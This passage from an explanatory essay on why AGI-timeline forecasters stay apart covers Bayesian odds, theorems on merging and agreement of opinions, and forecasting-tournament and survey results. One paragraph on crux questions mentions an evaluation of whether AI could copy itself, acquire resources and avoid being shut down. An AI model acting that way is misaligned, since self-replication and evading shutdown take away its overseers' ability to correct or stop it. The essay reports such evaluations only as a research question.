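| 1/100 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 1 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 91% | 82 |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% | 1 |

The percentage-point gap between two people's estimates grows before it shrinks, so they can hear the same news, agree on how much it should count, and end up further apart.

Very strong evidence narrows the gap between the estimates in percentage points, whether it favours AGI or counts against it. Moving the sceptic from 1% to 95% requires a combined likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. Eleven independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each would be enough, but few AI results are independent.

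Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what people use the estimates for. The sceptic, at 99%, and the believer, at 99.99%, would both plan for AGI. But a ticket that pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive is worth about a cent to the sceptic and a hundredth of a cent to the believer, so they would disagree by a factor of about 100 on the price of insuring against its absence.

### Merging of opinions

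In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result about people who start with different priors and see the same data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, sets out the theorem and its proof. Two people, with probabilities P and Q, watch an endless stream of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. After n observations, the distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event A in the future:

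dₙ = max over A of | P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) |

If two people's priors, P and Q, give positive probability to the same events, both people can assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, but not the reverse, only the person with the narrower prior, Q, can do so.

The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people's priors gave to the whole record so far. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the probabilities that the two people had just given to that observation. The first ratio eventually settles at a fixed positive number, and from then on they must be giving nearly the same probability to whatever comes next.

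QuantEcon illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts out giving heads a chance of 11%, and an optimist 89%. After 600 simulated tosses, 386 of them heads, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 63.5% and 64.7%. (For a coin with one fixed bias, merging actually follows from a different theorem, because both priors give any exact bias a probability of 0.)

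Their odds on the next toss started 64 times apart and finished only 1.05 times apart. This is consistent with the constant gap, which applies when they compare any two exact biases the coin might have, because they agree how probable the data are under each. But "the next toss lands heads" is a compound claim, so each person predicts it by averaging over all the biases, and both averages soon settle near the same value as data accumulate. Merging is slow by the stricter measure, dₙ, which is still 23 percentage points after 600 tosses and would take about 14,000 tosses to fall to 5, by QuantEcon's approximation.

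Estimates from forecasters who count years without AGI converge in the same way. Ines and Karl, the invented forecasters, start with first-year probabilities of 1/50 and 1/1,000, which differ by a factor of 20. With one virtual success, 70 years without AGI lower these to 1/120 and 1/1,070, which differ by a factor of about 9. The factor would fall to 1.9 after 1,000 years without AGI and to 1.1 after 10,000.

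The theorem's condition on zero probabilities fails if one person is certain that AGI is impossible and another is certain that it will arrive some day. Their probabilities that AGI will ever arrive stay 100 percentage points apart, however many years pass without it. Following Cromwell's rule would prevent this.

The theorem's requirement of endless data is the harder condition to meet. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can learn its probability from a long-run frequency, as people can with a coin. Anyone forecasting AGI by 2036 will get only about ten more years of data, and the theorem sets no limit on how long merging takes. Suppose two people assign prior probabilities of 10% and 1% to AGI being impossible, and otherwise share Davidson's central choices for calendar years. If 10,000 years then pass without AGI, their probabilities that it is impossible rise to 79%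 and 26%. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to 53, even though they interpret each year's evidence in the same way.

### Same prior, different evidence

Blackwell and Dubins assume different priors and shared evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree*, by the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), instead assumes a shared prior and lets the evidence differ. Its agreement theorem shows that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

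As an example of the theorem, suppose two forecasters share a prior of 20% for AGI by some date, or odds of 0.25. One has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and reaches 50%. The other has independent private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and reaches 11%. When they tell each other their posteriors, each can divide the other's posterior odds by the shared prior odds to get the other's likelihood ratio, without hearing the evidence. Both then multiply 0.25 by 4 and by 0.5, which gives odds of 0.5, or 33%.

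This doesn't work without a known common prior. When Erdil hears that Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%, he can't tell how much of it reflects evidence he lacks and how much reflects a prior he doesn't share. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that a common prior isn't enough, because Aumann's proof also needs unstated assumptions, for example that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update by Bayes' theorem.

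Aumann's theorem could in principle apply to AGI, since it doesn't require a repeated event, but it assumes a common prior. Economists usually justify that assumption by arguing that people with long shared experience will have learned the same probabilities. That is reasonable for the chance of rain in April, but not for AGI, because nobody has any experience of it arriving.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

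The gap in odds stays constant only if people agree on the likelihood ratios. Suppose AI systems set records on nearly every benchmark in 2027. Lena gives this a 60% chance if AGI arrives by 2036 and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 3. Omar suspects that companies chase benchmark scores hardest when general progress has stalled, so he puts the chances at 30% and 60%, a ratio of 0.5. If Lena started at 40% and Omar at 30%, and both apply Bayes' theorem correctly, she moves to 67% and he moves to 18%.

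It might seem that enough data would show which of them understands benchmarks better. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, prove that it may not. In their model, the world is in state A or state B, and people see an endless series of signals, each favourable to A or not. They don't know for certain what share of the signals would be favourable in either state. In the long run, they learn the actual share, ρ, and their odds settle at

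odds of A = prior odds × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

where f_A(ρ) is the probability density that a person gave to that share if A is true, and f_B(ρ) is the density if B is true. If a person was sure beforehand that most signals would be favourable in state A and most unfavourable in state B, one of the two densities is zero, and she ends up certain of the state. If she thought every share at least slightly possible in both states, the fraction is finite. Her prior then affects her answer forever.

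In a simplified version with invented numbers, A is "AGI is near" and a favourable signal is an AI result that beats expectations. Two forecasters are 90% sure that 70% of results will beat expectations if AGI is near and 30% will if it is far off. Both give a 10% chance that these percentages are reversed. After a million results, 70% of which beat expectations, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and it would be no higher after a billion. A forecaster who started at 10% ends at 50%, and one who started at 50% ends at 90%.

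A small disagreement about what the signals mean can do more to keep forecasters apart. Suppose one forecaster is almost sure that the share of favourable results will be 70% if AGI is near and 30% if it is not, while another is almost sure that it will be 90% or 10%. Each leaves a tiny probability that the results mean nothing. If the share turns out to be 70%, the first forecaster becomes nearly certain that AGI is near, while the second decides that the results are meaningless and goes back to her prior. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two such forecasters with priors of 1/3 and 2/3 end up at least 33 percentage points apart, whatever the share is. Before seeing the results, each is almost sure that she will learn the truth and that the other will not.

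This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which concerns predictions of future data. The two forecasters will come to agree about what share of results beat expectations, but they disagree about what that share implies for AGI. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) give an example in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests that the instruments are faulty. Similarly, someone who sees AI pass every test may begin to doubt the tests.

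They also prove that for any model in which people would eventually agree, some vanishingly small doubt about the signals would make them disagree permanently. Whether a particular kind of doubt has this effect can depend on how much probability people give to extreme surprises. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time and then diverge when people start using finer details of the data.

For AGI, the disagreement needn't be permanent. In the model, nobody ever sees the state directly, but at the end of 2036 people will be able to check whether AGI exists. They will agree on the answer only if they agree on a definition of AGI, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that some of them won't.

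### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to test whether informed people could persuade each other to agree. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and related developments. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. The organisers paid prizes for good explanations. To reward accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

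One question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. These are the final medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

For 2050, the experts as a whole gave odds 3.2 times those of the superforecasters. On a separate question about "advanced AI", defined by four tests including a two-hour Turing test, the median dates were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters.

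The superforecasters' answers moved closer together during the tournament. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and that of their answers about Bostrom fell by 42%. Among AI experts, the standard deviations rose by 35% and 207%, but only nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person changing their mind could account for much of the rise.

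Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions that will resolve too far in the future for a wrong answer to embarrass them.

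However, lack of convergence isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning. If perfect Bayesians had different priors but used the same likelihood ratios, the ratio between their odds would stay the same however much time passed. A better argument for the psychological explanation is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried others were.

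The size of the convergence also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gives before-and-after figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between the two groups' odds fell less, from 12.7 to 8.1. If neither group had persuaded the other, and both had only updated on the same reassuring news with a likelihood ratio of about a half, they would have finished at 3% and 0.24%. That gap of 2.8 points is almost as small as the real one.

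Karger read many of the exchanges. In some, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Those arguments didn't change people's estimates, but pointing out a key fact they had overlooked did. This is roughly what we would expect from Bayes' theorem, since a new fact comes with a likelihood ratio, while an opinion is useful only to people who trust its source.

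Some of the participants' answers were also inconsistent. Hadshar reports a survey taken after the tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because it includes every year up to 2070. The theorems about merging apply to people with consistent probabilities, which many people may not have on questions this remote.

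### A longer argument among fewer people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%, which left the worried group's odds still about 200 times the sceptics'. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to something outside the discussion, the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public.

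The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Both groups also expected AGI by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the worried group 88% that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

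Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that a "yes" would raise the sceptics from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies their odds by ten. But the sceptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. The institute therefore expected the question to close just 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. There is often evidence that would in principle change a sceptic's mind, but the sceptic tends not to expect it.

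### The same question nine months later

Events may matter more than discussion. We can check this with the expert panel whose AGI forecasts appear earlier. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Credit cards rate a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

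| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Because the question did not change, this is real convergence. However, the question is about impact, and someone could expect a 9 without expecting AGI.

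The individual answers look less orderly. Of the 264 respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If everyone had interpreted nine months of AI news in the same way, hardly anyone should have moved far down while others moved far up, so some people must have interpreted it differently or answered partly at random. Asking the same people twice in one week would show how much of the movement is noise.

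Over a longer period, the superforecasters seem to have moved much further. In 2022, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while experts gave 45.5%. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters and experts both implied about 40% by 2047 for the panel's own definition. The people and the definitions changed, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 3.2 times in the odds has more or less disappeared. A single shared likelihood ratio couldn't have closed that gap. It could have closed if the two groups had given different weights to the ways AI might develop, just as the two people watching the coin gave different weights to its possible biases.

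### Updating on a forecaster's record

Evidence can also change how much a reader trusts each forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens. The first forecaster thought the event six times as likely as the second did, so the reader's odds that the first has the better view of AI should rise sixfold. If the reader trusted them equally before, the first gets 86% of the weight. If the event had not happened, the odds would have shifted towards the second by a factor of 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

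If these forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 50% and 5%, the reader's average is 27.5% with equal weights. The new weights raise it to 44%, although neither forecaster has changed their estimate.

Todd provides forecasts, including his own, that can be checked against results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% a year before then. Most other forecasters predicted even less progress on both tests. He did better on METR's time horizons at 80% success. Most people expected three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April, and his forecast of six hours seemed on track.

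Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If another forecaster had given it 70%, that one event would multiply the odds favoring their view over Todd's by ten. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025. But Schmidt's view shouldn't get a similar factor now, because choosing a forecaster after the event overstates the evidence, just as choosing a milestone after the event does.

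Todd's explanation of his errors gives a small example of a hyperprior. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one. By the end of 2025 the data had favoured the faster trend, so he gave it more weight, and his forecasts became more accurate.

His record doesn't show that the most aggressive forecast is always best. His prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench,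 a cybersecurity test, where the result was 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group in the 2022 tournament had assigned to what AI achieved by mid-2025, so the groups can be compared directly.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
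| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But this counts the same progress in language models four times, so the combined ratio should be far closer to 4 to 1.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved. Experts on climate technology had also been more optimistic than superforecasters, but they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI was a field where progress turned out to be fast. If so, the AI experts' success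 with benchmarks is weaker evidence of insight than it seems.

### From benchmarks to AGI

The sixfold shift between two forecasters applies in full to their AGI estimates only if whoever understands next year's AI also understands AGI. Suppose a reader thinks that the person with the better short-term view has just a 60% chance of having the better view of AGI. After the event, the first forecaster has an 86% chance of having the better short-term view, so her chance of having the better view of AGI is

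0.86 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.40 = 57%

The reader's odds rise from 1 to 1.33 instead of 6, and her average probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 27.5% to only 31%. If the 60% were 90%, the odds would rise to 3.7 and the average to 40%.

Nobody has measured that number. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so their track records didn't favour either side of that dispute. Karger had expected something like this, because people who disagreed about the long run had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. An exponential curve looks nearly flat at the beginning, so someone who expects exponential growth and someone who expects a flat line may make nearly the same predictions for the next few years. If both gave an outcome the same probability, observing it can't shift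 any weight from one view to the other.

AI forecasters have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how that skill declines on other kinds of question. So an AI with an excellent record on elections may not be especially good at forecasting AGI.

A forecaster's short-term accuracy should count for more when the AGI forecast is also short-term. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends mostly on whether current trends continue, so forecasters who have been right about those trends for 18 months deserve extra weight on that question. The same record matters much less for AGI by 2100, because someone who misjudges the 2020s can still be right about the century.

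The tournament's question about Bostrom will provide a more direct test at the end of 2030. The AI experts gave a 9% chance that he will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he has, the result will favor the AI experts by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or 1.09, and a reader will have learned little about which group to trust on 2050.
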